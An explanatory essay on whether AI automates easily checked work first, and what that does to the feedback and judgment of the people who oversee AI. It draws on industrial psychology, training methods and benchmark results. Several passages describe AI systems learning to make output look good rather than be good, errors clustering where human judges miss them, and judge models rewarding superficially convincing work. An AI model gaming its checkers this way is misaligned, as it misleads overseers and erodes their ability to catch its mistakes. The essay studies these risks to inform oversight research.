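# Automating the checkable first: what it leaves to human overseers

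## The argument and what makes work hard to check

AI developers can most easily train their systems on work whose results a machine can check. A computer can run the tests on a new program in seconds and repeat them thousands of times a day, but advice on whether two hospitals should merge can't be scored for years, if ever. If AI takes over work like programming long before it takes over work like giving that advice, people will spend more of their time on judgments whose quality they seldom learn. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe also depend on human judgment, because they call for oversight, in which people monitor, judge and correct what AI systems do.

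The worry is that automation could starve the judgment that its own supervision needs. It rests on five premises:

1. Automation advances fastest on work that is cheap to check.
2. People keep the rest.
3. The rest gives people poorer feedback on how well they did.
4. Good judgment depends on feedback, and so does good calibration.
5. Oversight of AI depends on that judgment.

Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated forecaster who says "80 percent" a hundred times should be right about eighty times. Overseers need calibration because they have to decide what to check most closely, and a reviewer who is confident in a wrong judgment will not recheck it.

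### Where the argument comes from

Much of the argument goes back to industrial psychology. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in the process industries, where computers had begun to run the plant. She observed that designers who think the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both duties require knowledge of how the plant behaves, which "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". An operator who spends the shift watching a plant run smoothly has little chance to use that knowledge or get feedback on it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators monitoring automated plants in her day relied on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations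 would not have.

Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in the monitoring itself. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", since the operator has no clear standard to judge them by. The company cannot give the job to someone untrained either, because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point, unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

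But the work left to Bainbridge's operators was not especially hard to check. If an operator mishandles a manual takeover, the plant can start to oscillate, and the instruments will show it, even if he struggles to tell whether the fault is in the plant or in his own handling. The operators' problem was that they lacked practice, because faults were rare.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano brought measurement into the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test many approaches and keep the ones that work, but someone helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice cannot use trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano gave other examples, such as the difference between reducing reported crime and actually preventing crime. Easily measured goals have always been easier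 to pursue, but machine learning widens the gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for those that score well. People can fix the measures for a while as they go wrong, but Christiano feared that fixing them would eventually become too hard for human reasoning.

Christiano was writing about who steers society, and said little about whether overseers keep in practice. An observation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, connects the two subjects. He wrote that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether a programmer could specify it, as with typing or bookkeeping. For neural networks, it is whether someone can verify the result. A system can then practice, provided that it can start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. Bainbridge's operators were left with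 the tasks for which nobody could write the rules, and some of those gave excellent feedback. If Karpathy is right, today's workers are left with the tasks that nobody can easily score.

### Which premises are empirical

Premise 1 is a claim about machine learning, and simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect it to hold. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts include a correct one grows as 1 − e^(−pk), according to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), and a perfect checker can pick it out. A model that succeeds on one attempt in a hundred therefore has a 95 percent chance of success in three hundred attempts. Perhaps three of those attempts will be correct, but without the checker nobody would know which. Developers can also use the checker's verdicts to train the model. A training signal computed by an automatic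 check, such as a unit test or a proof checker, is called a verifiable reward.

Premise 2 is also empirical, and it could fail in two ways. AI may learn hard-to-check work anyway; Karpathy allowed that such skills might come from imitation or from generalization, in which a model applies what it learned elsewhere. People may also keep plenty of checkable work, for two reasons Bainbridge mentioned: automating some operations costs more than it saves, and the public will not accept certain dangerous systems without a human in them. The labor data so far are thin. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reviewed the evidence for a shift in human work toward specification, verification and oversight, and found it visible in experiments but barely so in the field.

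Premise 3 needs evidence, although it can look true by definition because people who keep the work that is hard to check would seem bound to get poor feedback on it. Premise 1 concerns what a machine can check during training, while premise 3 concerns what people learn about their own work, and a job can be hard to check in the first sense but easy in the second. A plumber finds out quickly whether a joint leaks, but no developer can have a robot solder ten thousand real joints overnight. If manual trades are slow to automate, residual work will include a lot of plumbing, which gives good feedback. Premise 3 therefore has to be tested job by job, and the jobs that matter most here are those of people who might oversee AI.

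Psychologists have long tested the claim behind premise 4 on doctors, forecasters and others. Premise 5 differs because it describes an arrangement that people chose and could change. Oversight relies on unaided human judgment only to the extent that its designers found nothing better.

### The terms

Checkability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably a given checker can tell whether a piece of work is good. The checker may be a person, a program or another AI system. Ground truth is the fact or outcome that settles whether a judgment was right, such as the biopsy result that follows a radiologist's reading of a scan. Feedback is information about ground truth that reaches the person or system that made the judgment, and feedback delay is the time between the judgment and the arrival of its ground truth. If a hospital never passes biopsy results on to the radiologist, the radiologist gets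 no feedback even though the ground truth exists.

Residual work is the set of tasks people still do after machines have taken over others. Its average character can change even when the people doing it do not. This is a composition effect, a shift in a group's average that comes only from which members remain in the group. For example, a team might make half its decisions on matters that resolve in a day and half on matters that resolve in a year, so its average feedback delay is about six months. If the team hands all the quick decisions to AI, the average immediately rises to a year, though everyone on the team is as competent as before.

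Automation can change the work people do, reduce their skill, and leave errors that automatic checks miss. Writers on automation often treat these three effects as one, although a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. A decline in skill is a change in the people themselves, and detecting it requires testing them on the same task at different times. Errors can survive automatic checks even if human work and skill stay the same. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still leak customers' data.

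Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided. To test whether a method succeeds, researchers need an answer key, a set of known correct answers that they withhold from the judge and use to score the method. *DeepFact* (2026) shows one way to make one. It asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from AI-written research reports, with claims of known status hidden among them. Some of these were genuine sentences that the researchers had altered to include a mistake, so they only had to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. This takes little work, but the key covers only the kinds of mistake its makers thought to plant. *DeepFact* partly addresses this by taking its kinds of mistake from a pilot study of real model failures.

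### What makes work hard to check

The best-known list of what makes work checkable comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. It has five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes a few seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions as better or worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

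Wei noted that most AI benchmarks lack the last property, but that developers can work around this by averaging many pass-or-fail results. He wrote the list to predict what AI will learn, and called the prediction "verifier's law". The list therefore describes what helps in training AI. People can learn with less, as a cook does who learns a good deal from making one dinner a night.

Work can be hard to check for several reasons, with different remedies. The mildest is expense. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, as Wei pointed out, but a developer with enough money can hire fact-checkers, so costly checks may hold up automation only briefly. Delay is harder to overcome, because no amount of money lets someone find out this year how a new ten-year investment will turn out. A learner that must wait for each result also gets very few results to learn from.

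Noise is a different problem, in which a verdict arrives but only loosely reflects the quality of the work. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes sources of noise among people who label statements as true, false or unverifiable. One person may call the same statement about Venus true one day and false another. Someone without medical knowledge may reject a true statement about vitamin D every time. An ambiguous item, like a claim that a recent study "proves" coffee cures depression, can mislead all the labelers in the same way. The distinction matters because repeating the labeling averages out one person's lapses and adding labelers reduces the effect of one person's ignorance, but neither corrects a mistake that everyone shares.

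Sometimes the ground truth never becomes available. A manager who turns down a job candidate does not see how that candidate would have done. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, discusses a graver problem, which is how researchers could establish that a very capable AI system is safe. They cannot put the system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the system itself. No later event would show whether they judged correctly, except the catastrophe they were trying to prevent.

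Work can also be hard to check because experts disagree about what good work is. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks for AI systems, proposes a test for this. Two experts read the description of a task, and each writes a program to check solutions. The standard is clear if anything that passes one program would also pass the other. "Make this game more fun" fails the test, and spending more money or time on checking would not change that.

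The last obstacle, which has no separate entry in Wei's list, is that work can be shaped to get past the checker, and this can ruin a check that used to be reliable. A human fraudster does this on purpose, but AI systems can do it without intent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train a model on the approval of human judges, its remaining mistakes will concentrate among those the judges are least likely to catch. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good, especially where checking is hard. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement. If it is correct, a reviewer's record on ordinary human work will overstate how well the same reviewer does on AI work, because the errors no longer fall at random.

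### Difficult, tacit, rare and high-stakes work

People often call work "hard to check" when it is troublesome in some other way, most commonly when it is hard to do. Wei gives the example of packing eleven equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. This is a hard problem, but a computer can immediately check any proposed packing and measure its size. *Good Benchmarks* lists "difficult" and "verifiable" as separate requirements.

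Tacit work is work that people can do or recognize without being able to say how. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Nobody can write down a full set of rules for this, but anyone can tell whether the answer is right. Programmers in the 1980s could not automate such tasks, but systems that learn from scored examples handle them easily. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the phrase "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is also systematically flawed.

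Rare events are a problem more for learning the work than for checking it. When a plant has a fault that occurs once in twenty years, everyone soon knows whether the operator coped, but operators can't learn much from one result every twenty years. Simulators help only with faults that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge noted that operators cannot learn unknown properties of a system, though they can practice solving problems with what they do know.

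High-stakes work can still be easy to check. Lives depend on landing an airliner safely, and the pilot knows within seconds how it went. But high stakes can leave people without ground truth to learn from. Pilots learn from thousands of landings, most of them uneventful, and from simulators that resemble the aircraft. Bowkis and colleagues fear that the first serious failure of advanced AI might be irreversible, which would make it too dangerous to learn by failing.

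### Five cases

A sudoku is the standard example of checkable work. Solving one may take an hour, but to check a finished grid, a person only has to look for repeated digits in the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and make sure the printed numbers are still in place. The difficulty of checking depends on the claim, however, and the same puzzle can contain both easy and hard claims. "This square is a 7", without the rest of the grid, may take long reasoning to confirm or refute. For logic puzzles of the kind that ask which pet the Dane owns, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measures how hard it is to reject a wrong answer by roughly the smallest number of clues that together contradict it. One clue may rule out the dog, while ruling out the cat takes four together.

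Wei uses the sum of two 900-digit numbers to show that checking can take as much work as doing, since the obvious check with pencil and paper is to add the numbers again. The sum has one correct answer, and nobody disagrees about the standards for judging it. By the definition used here, it is still highly checkable for anyone with a computer, which can add the numbers instantly. Someone checking by hand may be tempted to add only the last ten columns, which is quick but leaves the other 890 digits unchecked. Anyone who knew of this habit could take care over only the last ten digits.

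A diet recommendation, by contrast, takes less effort to make than to check. Wei's example, "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes seconds to say and years to test on a population. The ground truth exists, but it is expensive to obtain, and the results are noisy because people differ and do not stick to their diets. A dietitian who sees one client lose weight has therefore learned very little about the diet.

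A strategy memo that someone can score after six months is only slow to check, though it looks uncheckable on the day its author hands it in. If it contains dated predictions, such as that a competitor will cut prices by the summer, anyone can check them when the date arrives. The score doesn't account for luck or show how the rejected strategy would have done. There will also be few scores, because an author who waits for each result before writing the next memo will have only twenty after ten years. That is little for a person to learn from and far too little to train a neural network.

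The last case is the research agenda over which experts argue for years. It may combine every obstacle above: long delay, no agreement on what success would be, and advocates who are skilled at making the work look promising. Such disputes can end. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. They could correct their mistake because they could run the experiment, be wrong, and carry on. Researchers trying to make advanced AI safe may not get that chance. Of the five cases, this one best fits the argument's idea of residual work.

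### The checker and the tools

A machine turned checking the 900-digit sum from laborious to trivial, and extra information can do the same for other tasks. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* sorts tasks by the information a checker would need. In a "fully verifiable" task, the question alone determines the answer. In an "ideally verifiable" task, the answer is easy to check once the checker has some extra context, which works like a certificate, even if that context was hard to find. An "unverifiable" task has no efficient check. Because the scheme classifies tasks by information rather than effort, a task can be "fully verifiable" even if no practical computation could reach its answer.

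People can often do work once, in advance, that makes every later check fast. Wei's examples are preparing an answer key for a mathematics contest and writing thorough test cases for a programming problem. Formal proof makes mathematical arguments fast to check by having a computer verify each step. Human readers check proofs less reliably than the reputation of mathematics suggests. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four color theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error in it.

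Whether work can be checked automatically also depends on the quality of the attempts. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing a 2018 AI safety experiment, and scored three attempts from each against fourteen requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed a pass-or-fail test, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The paper argues that in 2023 the task would have seemed unfit for automatic scoring, because the attempts were too poor for a check to distinguish between them. This is a good reason not to assume that work which seems uncheckable will stay that way. But this was a single task, and a published paper had already established what a correct result looked like, whereas a new research agenda has no such reference.

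Work can also become harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen in safety research as AI systems produce more elaborate experiments and arguments, some of which people may be unable to follow. Human checkers also draw on their own experience of doing the work. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes that software engineers grade an AI system's attempt at a job they have just finished themselves, because this takes far less work than grading it from scratch. That advantage lasts only as long as engineers keep doing the job.

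## Does automation reach checkable work first?

The premise that automation advances fastest on work that is easy to check may mean that developers can train models for such work most easily, that finished models do it best, or that firms hand it over soonest. One of these can be true without the others. A developer may have a perfect automatic way to score a task but never train a model on it, because nobody would pay for the result. A model may draft excellent contracts in a test while law firms keep paying associates to draft them, because a partner is responsible for the wording. The larger argument depends on which work firms hand over, because that changes the work people do, but most of the evidence is about training and test scores.

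### Training on a checker's verdict

The mechanism behind the premise is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever the automatic check scored well. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced one widely used version in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem it runs through four steps:

1. The model attempts the problem several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
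2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program computes each attempt's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. A cap keeps any single adjustment small.

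Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The model gets no feedback on individual steps, but over many thousands of problems, the habits that tend to lead to correct answers become more common.

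With this method, a model learns nothing when all eight attempts earn the same reward, because no attempt is better than the average. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts about 92 percent of the time. Even with a perfect checker, then, developers need problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

A different problem arises when the checker rewards wrong answers. Suppose it passes every right answer but also 20 percent of the wrong ones. On average, it rewards 1.2 of the six wrong attempts along with the two right ones, so 1.2 of every 3.2 rewarded attempts are wrong. In a group where one wrong answer slips through, that answer gets an advantage of +1.29, the same as the two right ones, instead of the −0.58 it would get from an accurate checker. On a harder problem where only one attempt in a hundred is right, the same checker rewards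 about twenty wrong attempts for each right one.

Checkers usually fail on particular kinds of answer, and a model that is rewarded for one of those kinds will produce more of it. If the checker's mistakes were random, right answers would still get higher rewards on average, and the model would slowly learn to produce more of them.

### The case for the premise

Wei proposed the verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Neither claim implies that AI will remain unable to do tasks that are hard to check.

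Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem, scores them, and builds on the best. Such a system does not need to learn anything that applies to other problems. To pack eleven hexagons more tightly, for example, it can work on that problem alone until the score stops improving. A good checker therefore helps both in training the model and in searching for an answer when someone uses it.

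His evidence for the law is weaker than his explanation of it. He observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. To show that AI solved them because they were easy to check, he would need comparable benchmarks that were hard to check and that AI had failed to solve. By his own account, few such benchmarks exist, because benchmarks without an agreed, fast and reliable check have difficulty becoming popular.

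Economists used to distinguish automatable work by whether its rules could be written down, rather than by whether its results could be checked. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, divided tasks into routine ones, which a worker can do by following explicit rules, and nonroutine ones, for which nobody could write down the rules. Computers replaced people at routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, and made people more productive at nonroutine tasks, such as solving new problems or persuading others. This division fitted the American data from 1960 to 1998 well. It is now a poor guide to what machines can do, because its examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on personal checks, which machines can now do.

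Karpathy replaces the rule-writing test with the checking test. Among the things he expects AI to do better than top experts, he lists mathematics, code, and "amount of time spent watching videos". Viewing time is a cautionary example, because a video site can measure it to the second and a model can learn to maximize it without anyone checking whether the viewers spent their time well. He expects slower progress on creative and strategic work, and on tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense.

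Daron Acemoglu built a similar distinction into an economic forecast, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). *Easy-to-learn* tasks have an observable measure of success and a simple link between action and result. In *hard-to-learn* tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough and choosing a treatment, the right action depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Acemoglu argued that AI would have to learn hard tasks by copying people, so it would tend to perform about as well as the average person it copied.

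Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6 percent of the economy within ten years and cut their cost by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade. Allowing for smaller savings on hard-to-learn tasks lowers that gain by only about a fifth, to 0.53 percent. Most of his pessimism comes from the 4.6 percent, which he derived from early estimates of what AI could do and where using it would be profitable. His figures also date from 2024, before most of the progress that came from reinforcement learning.

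AI has not always automated checkable work first. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam, including the essays, but rated in the bottom five percent at Codeforces, a programming contest with automatic scoring. Developers had trained it mainly to imitate human writing and then to please human raters, neither of which requires a way to check whether answers are correct. AI became better at mathematics and competitive programming than at less checkable work only after developers began to train heavily on automatic checks. The premise, if true, applies to a training method that became dominant around the end of 2024, and another method could change the order again.

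### What models do best

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of that change. Epoch AI tested which kind of curve best predicted held-back results on four measures of AI progress. On three of them, progress made a one-off jump with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and then continued two to three times as fast as before. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers, and Epoch AI warned that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way.

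The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though it is also scored by computer. A model gets only five attempts at working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their training at such conditions, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If its explanation is right, automatic scoring makes fast progress possible, but developers still have to choose to train for the task.

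The most detailed recent results come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimization, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

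The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow.

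METR also added tasks that can't be checked quickly or automatically, and these bear most directly on the premise. In one, models had to design evaluations of AI that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged the designs. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the staff found none of them good enough to use. He also reports that METR rated the work of Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier it had placed every model clearly below. Both can be true only if the bar was lower than the standard METR would set for its own use, so this second-hand account doesn't show how close the best model came to a usable design. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

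Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too. Nobody yet knows whether they are improving more slowly there, because METR has few such tasks and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year cannot be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR has shown that models are worse at this kind of work today, but it has not shown that the gap will last.

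Evidence from inside AI companies is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much the AI agents used by its own staff could do. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents finished 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. Inference code is highly checkable, since engineers can measure whether it gives the right output and how fast. The agents therefore struggled with work that was checkable but difficult, so checkability is only one of the things that decide what AI can do.

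Models may also do worse on real work than on tests for reasons unrelated to checking. Faisal describes an analysis by the investor and author Ramez Naam, who used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. He got 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave a figure 41 times as long for OpenAI and 33 times as long for Google. Some of that gap may come from the absence of an automatic check, but real tasks also have vague instructions, missing background and large amounts of old code, and Naam's comparison cannot separate these causes.

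### Gains across the whole range of office work

The largest study of AI on ordinary office work found that models were not stuck on most of it, though they should have been if checkability determined progress. For that study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 3,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations, wrote realistic examples of each, and had over 40 models attempt them. People with experience of the job then rated the results from 1 to 9, by how a manager would view them. A rating of 7 or more counted as success, meaning the work was at least minimally sufficient without edits.

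By that standard, models succeeded at about half of all tasks lasting three to four hours in the second quarter of 2024, and at about 65 percent by the third quarter of 2025. Success rates ranged from 47 percent in legal work to 73 percent in installation, maintenance and repair. If the trend continues, the average rate will reach 80 to 95 percent by 2029. The researchers call this pattern a "rising tide," in contrast to a "crashing wave," in which AI suddenly goes from nearly always failing at a particular set of tasks to nearly always succeeding.

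The contrast with METR is smaller than it looks. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task their models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, close to METR's 3.6. But success in the Mertens data hardly depends on length. Starting from a 60 percent success rate, making a task ten times as long lowers the rate by only about 7.6 percentage points, and making it twice as long lowers it by about two. A small gain in quality is therefore enough to double the length of task the models can handle, and a worker would notice only a gradual improvement.

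This study does not test the premise directly, because it sorted tasks by length and occupation, not by how hard they are to check. It does rule out a strong version of the premise, in which AI stays poor at any work that lacks an automatic score, because models did acceptable work in law and management, which both lack one. The sample favors AI, since the researchers used GPT-4 to drop any task on which a language model seemed unlikely to save at least 10 percent of the time the task took. This removed most purely physical work.

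Raters can also judge only whether a marketing plan looks competent, not whether it will sell anything. For checkable work, the two judgments mostly agree. For a plan whose results take a year to arrive, a rating of 7 means that the model can produce something an experienced colleague would accept. That is enough for a firm to start using the model before anyone knows whether the plan is good.

Developers also train models on work that has no automatic check. They write a *rubric*, which is a list of specific criteria with a weight for each. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, three for asking when the pain began and two for plain language. A second AI model checks the answer against each criterion. An answer that meets the first and last scores 7 out of 10, and training uses that score as the reward, just as it would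 use the result of a unit test.

Anisha Gunjal and colleagues tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, their rubric-based method did up to about 30 percent better than training on a single overall grade from the judge model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a related method for Kimi K2 (2025), in which the model compared its own answers against rubrics on tasks such as creative writing. Moonshot kept retraining the judging part of the model on problems with verifiable answers, hoping that better judgment there would carry over to the other tasks.

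Rubrics weaken the premise, because they let developers train on advice and writing without waiting for results. But HealthBench also scores answers with a rubric and a model judge, so Gunjal and colleagues measured progress with the same kind of instrument they had used for training. Neither the training nor the test recorded whether a patient recovered. Like the faulty checker above, a judge model can also give high scores to work that only looks good, and training then rewards that work.

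### Forecasts and research taste

Two recent results look like stronger counterexamples because they concern judgment, which is supposed to be left to humans. One is about *research taste*, a scientist's sense of which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two. It gave 20 models eight unpublished research problems in AI. Each model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

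Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the benchmark. They defined taste as efficient use of computing time, so a researcher who needs ten hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert twenty has twice the expert's taste. The best model, Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' taste score doubled every 14 months before December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, showed no such acceleration.

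But Jaffe and Sherburn say they designed their problems to be easy to verify, with quick feedback. A model proposed an experiment, saw a score after it ran, and tried again. TasteVal therefore fits the premise well. It also shows that part of what scientists call taste was checkable all along, and that AI learned that part quickly.

Models still do worse than researchers at choosing the problem, which TasteVal leaves out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the verdict of experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. The paper estimates that another human researcher would agree on 77 percent. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed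 better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write over 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions but fell well short on concrete approaches.

These results agree, but all of them have trouble with the standard of comparison. Baig and colleagues could only score agreement with people, so a model with better taste than the researchers would have lost marks for it. They also kept only comparisons on which researchers felt strongly confident, which removes the most disputed proposals. *IdeaTaste* counts a brilliant idea as a miss if nobody published it in 2026. Tests whose only ground truth is human opinion can show AI catching up with people but can hardly show it overtaking them. Some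 of the human lead on hard-to-check work may therefore come from how people measure it.

Forecasting does not have this problem, because events show which forecasts were right. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots lost by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 1.25 points in the spring of 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the individual rankings that summer, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

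Slow feedback affects human forecasters far more than machines, so forecasting may not be the kind of work that the premise reserves for people. A person may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right, but a developer can take thousands of old questions with known answers, have a model that has not seen the answers forecast them, and score the results at once. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), using questions from the betting site Polymarket. A long delay protects human work from automation only where nobody kept a record of past judgments and their results.

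So neither TasteVal nor Metaculus refutes the premise, but Metaculus moves its boundary. Work that anyone can score in a form a computer can read belongs on the automatable side, even if the score arrives late. That probably includes the strategy memo with dated predictions, once a company has collected enough memos. People are left with less work than the original premise suggested, and that work is harder to check because it never gets a score or because experts would not agree on one.

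It also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Researchers build benchmarks where they can score the answers, so there are hundreds of tests of mathematics and code but only a handful that test choosing a research question. The tests of judgment are small, recent, and mostly scored by opinion. A lack of measured progress on hard-to-check work could mean that models are not progressing there, or that nobody has a good way to measure their progress. Wei and Epoch AI both rely on this uneven set of benchmarks, and more benchmarks of the usual kind would not settle the question.

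### What firms hand over

What firms hand over to AI depends on more than what it can do. Mertens and colleagues warn that adoption could take much longer than their success rates suggest, partly because fitting a model into a particular business has its own costs. Early usage data do lean toward checkable work. Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), sorted millions of conversations with the company's Claude models by occupation. About 37 percent matched tasks from computing and mathematical jobs, which employ under 4 percent of American workers. But that share may partly reflect Claude's popularity with programmers, who tend to try new software early. The next largest group was arts and media, mostly writing and editing, which have no automatic check. The conversations also show people using a chatbot for tasks, which is far from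 handing the work over to it.

Checkability affects a firm's decision to automate in two opposite ways. A firm that can test the output cheaply can safely let AI produce it, which favors checkable work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu (2026), bases its model of automation on the cost of doing work by machine compared with the cost of verifying it. But a firm that cannot tell good work from bad sees no loss when it switches to a cheaper source. If nobody at a company has ever found out whether its market analyses were right, a manager can replace the analysts with AI and see only the savings. Firms would then automate the hard-to-check work without checking it, instead of leaving it to people.

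## How the work left to people changes

If firms do hand over checkable work first, the immediate effect on people is simple to calculate. Imagine a desk at an insurance company that makes 1,000 judgments a month. It learns the next day whether 600 of them were right. It learns about another 300 within a year, and it never learns about the last 100. The company then gives an AI system the 600 judgments whose results arrive the next day.

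| When the desk learns the outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Next day | 600 (60%) | 0 |
| Within a year | 300 (30%) | 300 (75%) |
| Never | 100 (10%) | 100 (25%) |
| All judgments | 1,000 | 400 |

The never-scored share rises from 10 to 25 percent only because the quick judgments have been automated. There are still 100 never-scored judgments, and the same people make them with the same skill. Someone who sees only the staff's track record could easily mistake this change in the mix of work for a decline in skill. Suppose the staff are right 95 percent of the time on the quick judgments and 80 percent of the time on those that take up to a year. Their track record, which can include only judgments with a known outcome, then falls from 90 percent before the change to 80 percent after it.

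The desk has lost feedback but may have gained time. Suppose ten people work there and every judgment takes equally long. Each used to make 100 judgments a month and learn the outcomes of 60 the next day and 30 more within a year. If the company keeps all ten, each makes 40 judgments and can spend 2.5 times as long on each, but eventually learns only 30 outcomes. If it cuts the desk to four people, each makes 100 judgments again, with no extra time, and eventually learns 75 outcomes. Cutting staff therefore gives each remaining person more delayed feedback than keeping all ten would, but neither choice restores the next-day results.

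The change in the mix of cases does not by itself make any judgment worse. It can do harm only through the loss of feedback, and only if the cases that were quick to check taught people something about the slow ones. The extra time may even improve some judgments.

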